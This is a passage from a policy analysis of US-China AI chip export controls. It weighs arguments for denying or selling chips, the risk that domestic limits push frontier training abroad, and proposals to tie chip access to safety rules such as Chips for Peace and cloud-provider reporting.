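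McGuire's main historical comparison doesn't fit this prediction very well. He points out that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and then agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months. But the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s, and that superiority didn't produce an agreement. The two countries agreed because the crisis had frightened them both. The prediction also requires the United States to accept limits on itself when it would have the least need to.

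Other supporters of chip controls would negotiate sooner. Beall (2026), a former Pentagon official who leads the AI Policy Network, wanted Trump to use American leverage over chips at the summit to get a mandate for a narrow framework on AI weapons and runaway AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects to his adversarial framing. Amodei expects little from diplomacy unless someone produces truly convincing evidence of danger. He told ChinaTalk that treaties might make things 10% safer, and that the two countries should take that 10%.

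Another safety reason Anthropic gives for keeping Chinese developers behind is that they test less. According to its paper, only three of 13 top Chinese AI labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The paper also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreak, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs have often released their models with open weights, so users can remove any safeguards. Chip controls could delay dangerous models from these developers, but wouldn't make the developers test more carefully.

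### Military and commercial reasons

Many supporters would want the controls even if a lead did nothing for safety testing. In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei writes that the goal is to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, and he doesn't mention testing as a reason. He contrasts a "bipolar" world, in which China also has millions of chips and could put more of its talent and capital into military uses, with a "unipolar" one, in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that dictators have traditionally needed people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit on repression.

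Others put similar reasons first. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that American military, intelligence and economic leadership may depend on winning at the AI frontier. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, says the contest is over whether AI will serve governments that restrain power or governments that concentrate it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, traces the idea of compute as a chokepoint to people worried about AI alignment, and connects it to Washington officials' broader enthusiasm for chokepoints.

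People who support denying chips for these reasons want the same chip policy as those who make the safety argument, but they would use the resulting lead differently. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told a House committee in April 2026 that the first country to build AI that meaningfully speeds up its own improvement will gain an advantage that others may never overcome. Someone who believes this has good reason to oppose a six-month delay.

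Supporters of denying chips to China also openly give commercial reasons. McGuire warns that H200 sales could let Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones around the world. In the good scenario in Anthropic's paper, Chinese AI companies win no significant market share outside a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic sells AI models, so it would gain from that outcome whether or not it made anyone safer. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China with "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence".

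Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to check its factual claims against other sources, particularly those about Chinese competitors, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong. McGuire and IFP don't sell AI models, and they reach much the same conclusions about chips. Amodei also advocates rules that would bind his own company.

### Who would make the leader slow down

The export controls don't require American developers to use any of their lead for safety. A US company with a longer lead could test its models more, or it could release new ones just as fast and collect the profits.

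Some supporters of the controls don't want an obligation either. Feith told the Senate that export controls are consistent with "light-touch" regulation at home. McGuire wants to expand the American lead as much as possible, which is hard to do while giving some of it up. Even if the lead grew much larger, politicians could still argue that China will catch up if the United States regulates, since they can always call for a larger lead.

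Amodei's early reply was that a lead makes caution possible but does not guarantee it, and he told ChinaTalk that the plan "may be futile". In January 2026 he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and regulation of AI companies, even in the mild forms Anthropic had proposed.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's later and more substantial reply, published in June 2026, proposes mandatory testing for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Qualified third parties would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The paper also proposes that democracies form a coalition that shares chips among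 its members, denies them to adversaries and coordinates safety rules.

The testing law would make testing mandatory and deal with competition among American companies. But Congress could adopt either the law or the chip controls without the other. If it tightened the controls and left testing voluntary, that would be enough for the military and commercial arguments, but the safety argument would still depend on the goodwill of the leading companies.

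Another reply is that safety measures slow a leader so little that it has no reason to skip them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete proposed safety rules would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, against a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that is right, the United States can adopt such rules without losing its lead, but it could also do so with a much smaller advantage, so the rules don't justify widening the gap. A long lead matters for precautions that cause longer delays, such as holding back a finished model for six months.

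## The case for selling chips to China

Critics of the chip controls disagree about what is wrong with them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants to sell chips to China because he thinks doing so gives the United States leverage over Chinese developers. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that chips limit AI progress less than they used to. Paul Triolo, a consultant who writes on Chinese technology policy, and Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, object that the controls damage relations between the two countries that most need to agree on AI safety. People often combine these arguments, but Huang's conflicts with Chatham House's, because supplying the best chips gives the United States little leverage if China can do well without them.

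### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Huang's argument starts with CUDA, the software platform developers use to write AI programs for Nvidia's chips. Moving those programs to another company's chips takes a lot of rewriting and tuning. By Huang's count, half the world's AI developers are in China. If they build on Nvidia chips, their models run best on Nvidia chips, which gives foreign customers who adopt those models a reason to buy American hardware rather than the Huawei chips they would have reason to buy if Chinese developers had to build on those. A policy that loses those developers "hurts us more", Huang told reporters in October 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025).

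Many of those foreign customers already use Chinese models. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quotes a member of a congressional commission on China who counted 17 Chinese models among the top 20 on Hugging Face, where developers share open models. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, argues that if Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei has its home market to itself and can spend the revenue on better chips.

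Huang made his fullest case in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in thetranscriptdesk's *Jensen Huang*. He would offer American companies the newest chips first, and he doesn't propose selling China everything.

One safety argument for selling chips to China is that it gives Washington leverage. If Chinese developers need American chips, Washington can threaten to cut them off, and it has some idea of how much compute they have. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, who supports the controls, concedes in The Cipher Brief that a technologically autonomous China poses a greater risk of strategic surprise. The newsletter Big Technology suggests an argument that Huang probably couldn't make openly, that exporting Nvidia's technology makes American values more likely to shape the world's models. But leverage makes models safer only if Washington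 uses it to demand safety measures, and the H200 licence conditions require none.

The argument works only if Chinese developers find it hard to switch away from American chips, Beijing lets them buy those chips, and the benefit of the resulting dependence outweighs the harm the extra compute could do.

Patel doubted that switching computing platforms is so hard. He noted that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that selling iPhones and Teslas in China didn't stop Chinese rivals from overtaking them. Huang replied that people can change car brands far more easily than computing platforms. That's true for small developers, but the largest AI companies can afford to rewrite their software.

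The bigger problem is that Beijing's policy is to develop its own chips whether or not it can buy foreign ones. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but don't change this policy. They cite reports that Beijing approves some imports only if the buyer also purchases domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio, and they expect the H200 to be a stopgap. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

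Huang himself has explained why a government would avoid such dependence. He said China's military can't rely on American technology because access could be "limited at any time", Tom's Hardware reported. The same reasoning applies to China's banks, power grid and AI companies. Beijing's incentive to prevent dependence grows with the leverage that dependence would give Washington.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice China's expected output of comparable chips that year. Those H200s would provide nearly as much computing power as the largest American site has. Patel pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Because an American company developed such a model first, it could withhold the model while others fixed their software. With more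 chips, a Chinese developer might have been first, or could have run many more copies of such a model.

Huang answered that China already has enough compute to train a model like Mythos, and that the United States has 100 times as much as anywhere else. The Epoch AI estimates given earlier imply that it has only about seven times as much as China, so a million chips would matter much more than Huang's figure suggests. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports that in May 2026 he said China has "all the chips they need" and that Huawei now exports its own. If he is right, selling American chips to China would do little harm, but it would also do little to make China dependent on them.

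Nvidia would gain the most from selling chips to China. It wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory after the US government began requiring licences for the H20 (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips fell from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025). The US government would collect its 25% tariff, and Chinese internet companies would get better chips than Huawei can sell them.

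### Whether the controls wear out

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls treat hardware as a permanent chokepoint when it no longer is one. Developers can also improve models through better algorithms and designs and more efficient inference, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to do so. DeepSeek's low-cost models are the main example. Chatham House adds that demand for AI makes smuggling more lucrative. It also argues that a country's economic gains depend on how widely it uses AI, and that smaller models are often good enough for this.

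Scarcity also creates customers for Chinese chips. Graylin was working in China when the United States imposed its restrictions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he recalls that officials called his friends in the chip industry the next day to offer money and help finding buyers. New rules then required data centres to buy some of their chips from domestic suppliers. Chipmakers that had struggled to sell products three to five years behind the leaders now had revenue to improve them. Graylin says a Chinese food delivery company has since trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights entirely on Huawei chips.

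This argument holds only if the controls, rather than Beijing's own plans, drive the adaptation, and if the results narrow the gap with the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the adaptation to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus. Even if the controls started the push for domestic chips, lifting them might not end it, since Beijing now knows that Washington can cut off supplies.

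Amodei's reply about DeepSeek also applies to the gap, since developers with more compute can use the same methods. Suppose American developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and a Chinese laboratory finds a method that triples what each chip can do. If it publishes the method, as DeepSeek often does, both sides triple their effective compute and the ratio stays at ten. If it keeps the method secret, the ratio falls to about three until the Americans find a similar one. Rasser says efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier", where developers need both.

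Graylin's partial answer is that extra compute brings small returns. He says that ten times the compute might only halve a model's error rate, and that Chinese companies come within 2% or 3% of American ones on benchmarks while spending less than a tenth as much. But benchmarks can understate the difference, because a model that fails slightly less often at each step can complete much longer tasks.

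The argument is stronger for a fixed level of danger. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who supports the controls, told The Cipher Brief that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. A model doesn't have to be the best to help someone make a pathogen. Efficiency gains will therefore bring today's dangerous abilities within reach of developers with far fewer chips, and export controls can only delay this.

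Chatham House concludes that, for safety, governments should use several layers of control. They could limit the compute available for training powerful models, restrict which queries people can run and at what scale, and verify who uses frontier models through the cloud. An adversary would find it harder to get around all of these than to smuggle chips. Chatham House still expects export controls to remain a key tool and objects to relying on them alone, so its argument isn't really a case for selling to China. Huang uses the point about efficiency to argue for sales, from which Nvidia would again profit. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would lose, since they benefit from the scarcity.

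### Rhodium's two scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how looser or stricter policy would change the American lead in compute. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies rent American compute through the largest US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the US government cracks down on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows the estimated ratio of US compute to the compute Chinese companies could use, including what they rent abroad.

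| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in every column. Supporters of sales can object that the policy affects which column applies, because strict controls would make Chinese production grow quickly. The best case for their argument is that China's chipmakers succeed under strict enforcement and fail under the transactional policy. On these figures, the US lead in 2030 is then five to one under either policy, and strict enforcement still gives a larger lead in 2027.

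Selling or renting chips to China might work better for the United States after 2030, when a China with its own chip industry would be harder to restrain than one that rented from American companies. When Patel spoke of "critical years", Huang asked which years he meant. How much the benefit after 2030 matters depends on what Rhodium calls the fundamental question, whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the leading country a decisive advantage. If it would, the lead in 2027 could matter more than anything after 2030, but if AI's effects build up gradually, the long-term market matters more.

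Renting also fixes a weakness in Huang's argument, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer, while Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold. Rhodium thinks that either policy requires stopping smuggling and unregulated rental, so even its transactional policy would need substantial regulation. It expects Washington to act inconsistently, without committing to either policy, while Beijing continues to build its own industry.

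### Room for joint work on safety

Triolo argued in The Cairo Review in 2025 that nobody can build a global safety regime without China's government and companies, and that American policy "has blocked" progress towards one. For example, the United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences.

Triolo also thinks the controls raise the risk of war. If each government believes that the first to reach human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage, neither can let the other get there first. Either might attack the other's data centres, and Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American developers depend on. He proposes regular talks between the two governments, with looser controls on inference chips as one way to build trust.

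Graylin proposes hotlines between the two governments, so that neither mistakes a terrorist's cyberattack for the other's, and an agreement to warn each other about security flaws in their banks and power grids. He also wants the machines that synthesise proteins and other molecules, which both countries make, to block dangerous sequences. These measures would protect both countries from criminals and terrorists, whom he considers a bigger danger than a deliberate attack by either state.

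The safety argument for selling chips is that an agreement with China would reduce risk more than a lead over it would, and that easing the controls would make an agreement more likely. This holds only if the controls are a main obstacle to agreement and Beijing is willing to make safety commitments if Washington removes them. McGuire predicts instead that Beijing will accept limits only once it sees it can't catch up.

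The two governments have in fact held talks on AI risk while chip controls were in force:

| Date | Talks or agreement | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Government talks on AI in Geneva | 2022 and 2023 controls |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same, with stricter rules on chip-making equipment |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to new AI safety talks | H200 sales possible with a licence, stronger chips effectively barred |
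| September 2026 | First AI dialogue within the trade talks, then agreement on a channel for AI incidents | The same |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | New controls on renting chips |

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) gives the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account of the September dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that, days later, the two sides agreed on the incident channel and scheduled another round for November.

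This record contradicts the claim that controls rule out talks. The 2024 talks took place under much stricter policy on sales to China, and the November 2026 agreement came in the same week as the rule on remote access. Bessent, who announced the November agreement, said competition wouldn't affect it and that American companies should keep their lead. A friendlier policy may still have helped, since the 2026 agreements followed the H200 decision and a trade truce. Talks can also be useful without much trust. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials said talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

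However, the agreements only set up ways to communicate and state a principle about military decisions. They don't require either country to test its models or limit training. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Triolo could fairly reply that talking is easy and that the controls still obstruct any binding agreement.

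Chips are one obstacle to a binding agreement, and American opposition to global AI regulation is another. On the day of the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump rejected such regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Selling China more chips wouldn't change the American position. It would give Beijing something it has long asked for, and unless Washington made the sales conditional, Beijing wouldn't have to promise anything on safety in return.

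## The case that limits at home send training abroad

Developers also face limits in their own countries, including slow grid connections, building permits, local opposition and safety laws. Some companies, officials and researchers argue that these limits move frontier training to the Gulf, to allied countries or to developers in China, rather than stopping it. If so, a country that makes training difficult loses investment and tax revenue, and perhaps its say over how safely developers train their models.

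People who accept that limits at home send training abroad disagree about what to do. The White House and OpenAI want the United States to loosen its limits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, want democracies to build data centres together under shared security standards.

### Why a limit might move training

The argument is that developers can move their computing abroad, that limits at home cost them more than moving would, and that the countries they move to supervise them less.

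Computing power is mobile mainly before it is installed. Companies used to put data centres near their users to keep response times short. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that AI sites no longer follow this pattern, and that the Middle East attracts them with financial incentives and available land. A training run doesn't serve users, so a developer can train a model in Abu Dhabi and sell it in Ohio. Chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost of an AI data centre, and they cost roughly the same everywhere.

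The evidence for the second step comes from a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which compares a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They estimate that the American version is worth about $10 billion over its life, and that various setbacks would reduce this as follows:

| Setback at a 100-megawatt US data centre | Lost value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
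| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers pay 60% | $172 million |

On these figures, a company should be willing to pay twice the US price for electricity if that lets it open a year earlier. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the most attractive of the ten countries, 3.5% ahead of the United States in second place. Another year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

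The differences between countries are small enough that other risks can reverse them. The baseline leaves out the 2026 war with Iran. The UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States in a short-war scenario, with a six-month delay and higher shipping and insurance costs, and 7.8% behind in a prolonged war.

These estimates don't cover safety laws. A company can avoid a grid queue in Virginia by building somewhere else, because the queue is local. But a safety law often applies to the developer or to the model it sells, so moving the servers may not avoid it. The argument is therefore stronger for grid connections and permits than for safety laws, although its supporters often list them together.

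The third step depends on the destination. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) warned that nondemocratic countries with capital, available energy and flexible regulation want to build frontier-scale data centres. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. But Finland, Canada and India, the three countries that would overtake a delayed United States, are all democracies. Finland is also subject to the European Union's AI Act, so a developer that moved there from Texas could end up with more supervision.

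### Relocation, displacement and delay

Suppose an American developer can't get power for a new site in Virginia until 2029. It might rent a site in the UAE and train its model there in 2027 (relocation). A competitor that already has power might train a better model first (displacement). Or the developer might wait and train its model in 2029 (delay). These outcomes have very different effects on safety, though people often treat them as one.

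When a developer relocates its training abroad, its home government can still regulate it, and the main new risks come from the host country. In late 2024, IFP cited two projects as signs that power shortages were pushing AI firms abroad: Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the UAE's G42, and a US-owned company's plan for a five-gigawatt campus in Brazil. It warned that most training might have to happen outside the United States unless power generation grew faster. That hasn't happened so far, since the United States still has about 72% of the world's AI compute.

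If a limit leads one American company to overtake another, little changes, because the same government can regulate both. But Washington would have almost no authority over the leading developer if a Chinese company took the lead. The likelihood of that depends on how much training the limit prevents. If the American lead is about eight months, as McGuire estimated, a year-long ban on all frontier training would eliminate it. A slow grid connection at one site would not, because American developers have many other sites and about seven times as much compute as China.

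In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the bill would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Critics in both parties predict that a moratorium would send AI development abroad rather than delay it, and say it would disarm the United States, according to VTDigger's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data center production* (2026).

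The bill also tries to prevent relocation by banning exports of AI chips to any country that lacks similar protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's Senate office. An American developer couldn't simply build in the UAE, because the new site would need chips covered by the ban. Chinese developers could still use Huawei's chips, so the ban would slow displacement but not rule it out. VTDigger considers the bill nearly impossible to pass.

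A new American data centre in Abu Dhabi may be an example of relocation, but it doesn't show that China is taking the lead. A company that waits loses the $550 million given in the table, but some companies will accept that loss rather than move.

### The deregulatory version

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure in the United States at the necessary speed. It recommends exempting more data-centre projects from full environmental review, opening federal land to them and keeping existing power plants running. Federal agencies would also consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding,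 and could give less to states whose rules might make it less effective.

The plan accepts some regulation and safety work. It says Washington shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws, and it calls for more research on how models work and how to evaluate them. Its main concern is China displacing the United States, rather than American companies moving abroad.

OpenAI makes the same case in more detail. In March 2025 its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), told the White House that state AI laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He counted 781 AI-related bills proposed in US states that year. If complying with such a law slows OpenAI down and DeepSeek ignores it, DeepSeek gains even if no training moves abroad. Lehane also warned that if the United States didn't act quickly, hundreds of billions of dollars of global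 investment would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.

In a second letter that October, Lehane (2025) focused on electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. He proposed that the United States build 100 gigawatts a year to close what he called the "electron gap". He also recommended faster environmental reviews and letting data centres connect before grid upgrades are finished, if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

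The gap with China is a poor measure of the problem, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that China already has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce, so more Chinese power plants would add little training unless China also got more chips. A better measure is whether the United States has enough power for the chips American companies can buy. If it doesn't, some of those chips may go abroad even if China builds no new power plants.

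OpenAI wants more than deregulation. In *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), it also asks for government loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and for priority access to scarce equipment such as transformers and gas turbines. Such support would reduce OpenAI's costs whether or not it ever considered training abroad.

In the October letter, OpenAI also asks Congress to override state laws on frontier-model safety for companies that work voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates models. It wants the government to fund CAISI fully, and one competent federal evaluator could well do better than dozens of states. But the proposal would replace legal obligations with voluntary testing. The electricity shortage doesn't justify that, because overriding a state's testing requirement wouldn't connect a data centre to the grid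 any sooner.

Other companies support parts of this programme. According to TechTarget, Google also asked for federal rules on frontier AI to replace state ones. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Anthropic welcoming the plan's focus on building infrastructure faster. A company can agree that permits are too slow without wanting weaker safety laws.

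### The allied version

Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that delays are the main problem but don't think the United States can solve it alone. American grid capacity is limited, and legislators in several states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed bills to block new data centres. Some foreign customers will also need local computing because of privacy laws or because their applications need fast responses.

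The Gulf states could take some of the extra demand, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against relying on them. They cite the Gulf governments' ties to China, their interest in AI surveillance, and the danger of attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. The Gulf countries also generate much less electricity than the United States, about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023 compared with 4,300.

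They propose a loose coalition of democracies instead. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe renewable energy and a cool climate, and Australia solar power. Members would speed up their reviews of one another's investments and could get preferential access to chips, in return for meeting shared standards on matters such as data-centre security. CNAS (2025) proposes a narrower arrangement, using the AUKUS security partnership to make Australia and the United Kingdom trusted partners in frontier AI. OpenAI's March submission also suggested an allied arrangement, a "Compact for AI" which, like the coalition, would include common standards for protecting data centres.

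Members of the Carnegie coalition would also loosen some limits at home, but with conditions. A government could move a data centre to the front of the grid queue if its owner paid for new power lines, used clean energy or agreed to reduce its demand at peak times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these cut their grid demand 1% of the time. They oppose subsidies, because a project that can get power quickly will be profitable without them.

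Proponents say they aim to build a larger share of AI infrastructure in democracies without speeding up construction overall. This is plausible while chips are the bottleneck, since a new site in Canada would mostly use chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If chips became plentiful, faster construction would mean more training overall.

Shared security standards would make models harder to steal, but they don't require anyone to test whether a model is dangerous. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest common rules on third-party testing and incident reporting, though they leave the details open. They expect the coalition to make common AI rules easier to agree on once the infrastructure is in democracies.

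Before construction, governments compete for the developer, so each has a reason to offer easy terms. Afterwards, the host government has more leverage because the developer can't move the building or the grid connection. But in the financial model, owners replace their chips every four years, and they could install the next set in another country. A coalition would have more influence if its members agreed on testing rules before competing for sites.

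### Whether developers would really leave

A developer that wants looser rules gains from threatening to leave even if it intends to stay. Governments can't see its internal plans, and host countries eager for investment have no reason to contradict it. In its October letter, OpenAI warned that limited electricity threatened America's lead. In the same letter, it reported nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity at its American Stargate sites and said it was ahead of schedule on its commitment to invest $500 billion.

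The warning may still have been sincere, since a company can build quickly and still want more power. But governments shouldn't treat stated plans as commitments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that two-thirds of data-centre power requests "vanish" when developers are asked to pay for their place in the grid queue.

A company that moves its servers abroad keeps its headquarters and its customers. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Veld and Baker (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government can regulate those operators directly and control the export of their chips. The host country still gains some control, because it can inspect the site, tax it or cut off its power.

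Access to customers probably does even more to keep developers from moving. In the Carnegie estimates, 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5%, so losing around 2% of revenue would cancel the UAE's 3.5% advantage. A developer wouldn't gain by moving to avoid a safety law if it lost access to even a modest market as a result. It would gain even less if the law applied to every model sold in that market, wherever the developer trained it.

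Supporters of the migration argument can reply that the risk depends on where the most capable model is trained, not on the share of data centres that moves. A single training run produces that model, and it may need only one site for a few months. If 95% of American compute stayed at home but that run took place somewhere with poor security, a thief could still take the most dangerous weights. RAND, a research organisation, warns that moving AI infrastructure abroad could increase the risk of intellectual property theft.

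This gives governments good reason to pay special attention to the largest training runs, which are also the ones they can most easily influence. A frontier site is too large to hide, and one in the Gulf needs American export licences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed building data centres with the UAE and turned to American sites after officials in Washington objected, according to Transformer. OpenAI has since planned a large site in the UAE as well, so an administration can drop such objections.

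## The case for tying access to chips to safety rules

Governments could also make access to chips depend on meeting safety conditions. A buyer might have to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and would lose its supply if it didn't. Supporters want to use the scarcity of chips to make AI safer wherever the chips go, instead of only keeping one country ahead.

### Why compute suits this purpose

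*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons to regulate AI through compute. A large training run is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Compute is excludable because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. It is also quantifiable, since governments can count chips and operations. Finally, a few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the supply of the lithography machines used to make chips. These properties help a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems they build and when.

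Each property has limits. A supplier can't easily take chips back, so its leverage comes mostly from being able to refuse the next order. Counting the operations used in training measures the size of the run but not what the model can do. Compute is therefore a good way to decide which models need testing, but it can't replace the tests.

Detection also gets harder as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, or about 290 H100s for 100 days instead of 290,000. A government could keep lowering its threshold, but it would then have to monitor more and more ordinary users.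 Like export controls, conditions on chips can therefore only delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

### Chips in return for regulation

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, makes the best-known proposal of this kind. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, modelled it loosely on the international system for nuclear energy. Countries that join would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home, to a common standard aimed at preventing global catastrophes.
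- They would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members.
- They would work together to keep chips, cloud computing and dangerous models from countries that stay outside.

If Brazil joined the agreement, it would pass a law requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. In return, it might get subsidised access to models, computing capacity for inference, or cash. Experts from a central organisation and from other member countries would check that Brazil enforced its law. If it didn't, the members could expel it and cut off its supply of chips. The agreement wouldn't cover models without seriously dangerous abilities, which each country could regulate as it liked.

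Unlike export controls alone, tying chip access to safety rules would also bind the leading country, because the United States would have to regulate its own developers. The safety argument for denying chips to China depends on such regulation, but export controls can't guarantee it. American politics makes it difficult. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Congress has so far done little to rein in the industry and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If Washington asked another country to adopt strict testing laws, that country could reasonably ask why OpenAI and Google don't face the same ones.

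The arrangement would also give the United States a lot of power over other members. Washington could threaten expulsion to win a trade dispute unrelated to safety. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, and points out that the controls depend on allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But American law already covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, so Washington needs its allies' consent less than the supply chain suggests. Without real checks on the United States, buyers would have good reason to look for chips elsewhere, even if they were worse.

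Countries that refuse the safety rules would struggle for now to find enough chips elsewhere, since Huawei makes so few. China itself seems unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in order to get more H200s, because Beijing has limited its companies' purchases of them to avoid depending on American chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, and notes that China has shown some openness to preventing an AI catastrophe. Still, tying chips to safety rules would probably work better in the Gulf, India or Brazil than in China, the country best able to train a frontier model without American help. China could also sell chips to other countries without any safety conditions if its production grows quickly.

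O'Keefe acknowledges other problems. Most AI chips are used for harmless work, unlike highly enriched uranium, and nobody yet knows how to verify their use at an acceptable cost. Governments may also enforce the rules less strictly on their national champions or their own military projects.

### Cloud companies as checkpoints

O'Keefe would find frontier developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing. Lennart Heim and colleagues developed this idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They proposed that cloud companies secure the models on their machines, keep records for regulators, verify what large customers are doing and help enforce the rules.

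A cloud company is well placed to enforce safety rules because it knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can stop the service at once. A government could require the company to report any customer whose rentals might add up to 10^26 operations. Reaching that total would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, so the rule would affect very few customers.

A developer could try to avoid the rule by spreading its training over several sites or companies, so that no single provider saw all of it, though this would slow the training. To prevent this, all providers could report to one office, which would add up each customer's use. BIS already counts linked data centres together under its November 2026 rule. Central reporting works only if the providers know who their customers really are and the countries involved share their records. It also misses companies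 such as Google that train in their own data centres, where no separate provider can check on them.

### What governments have actually required

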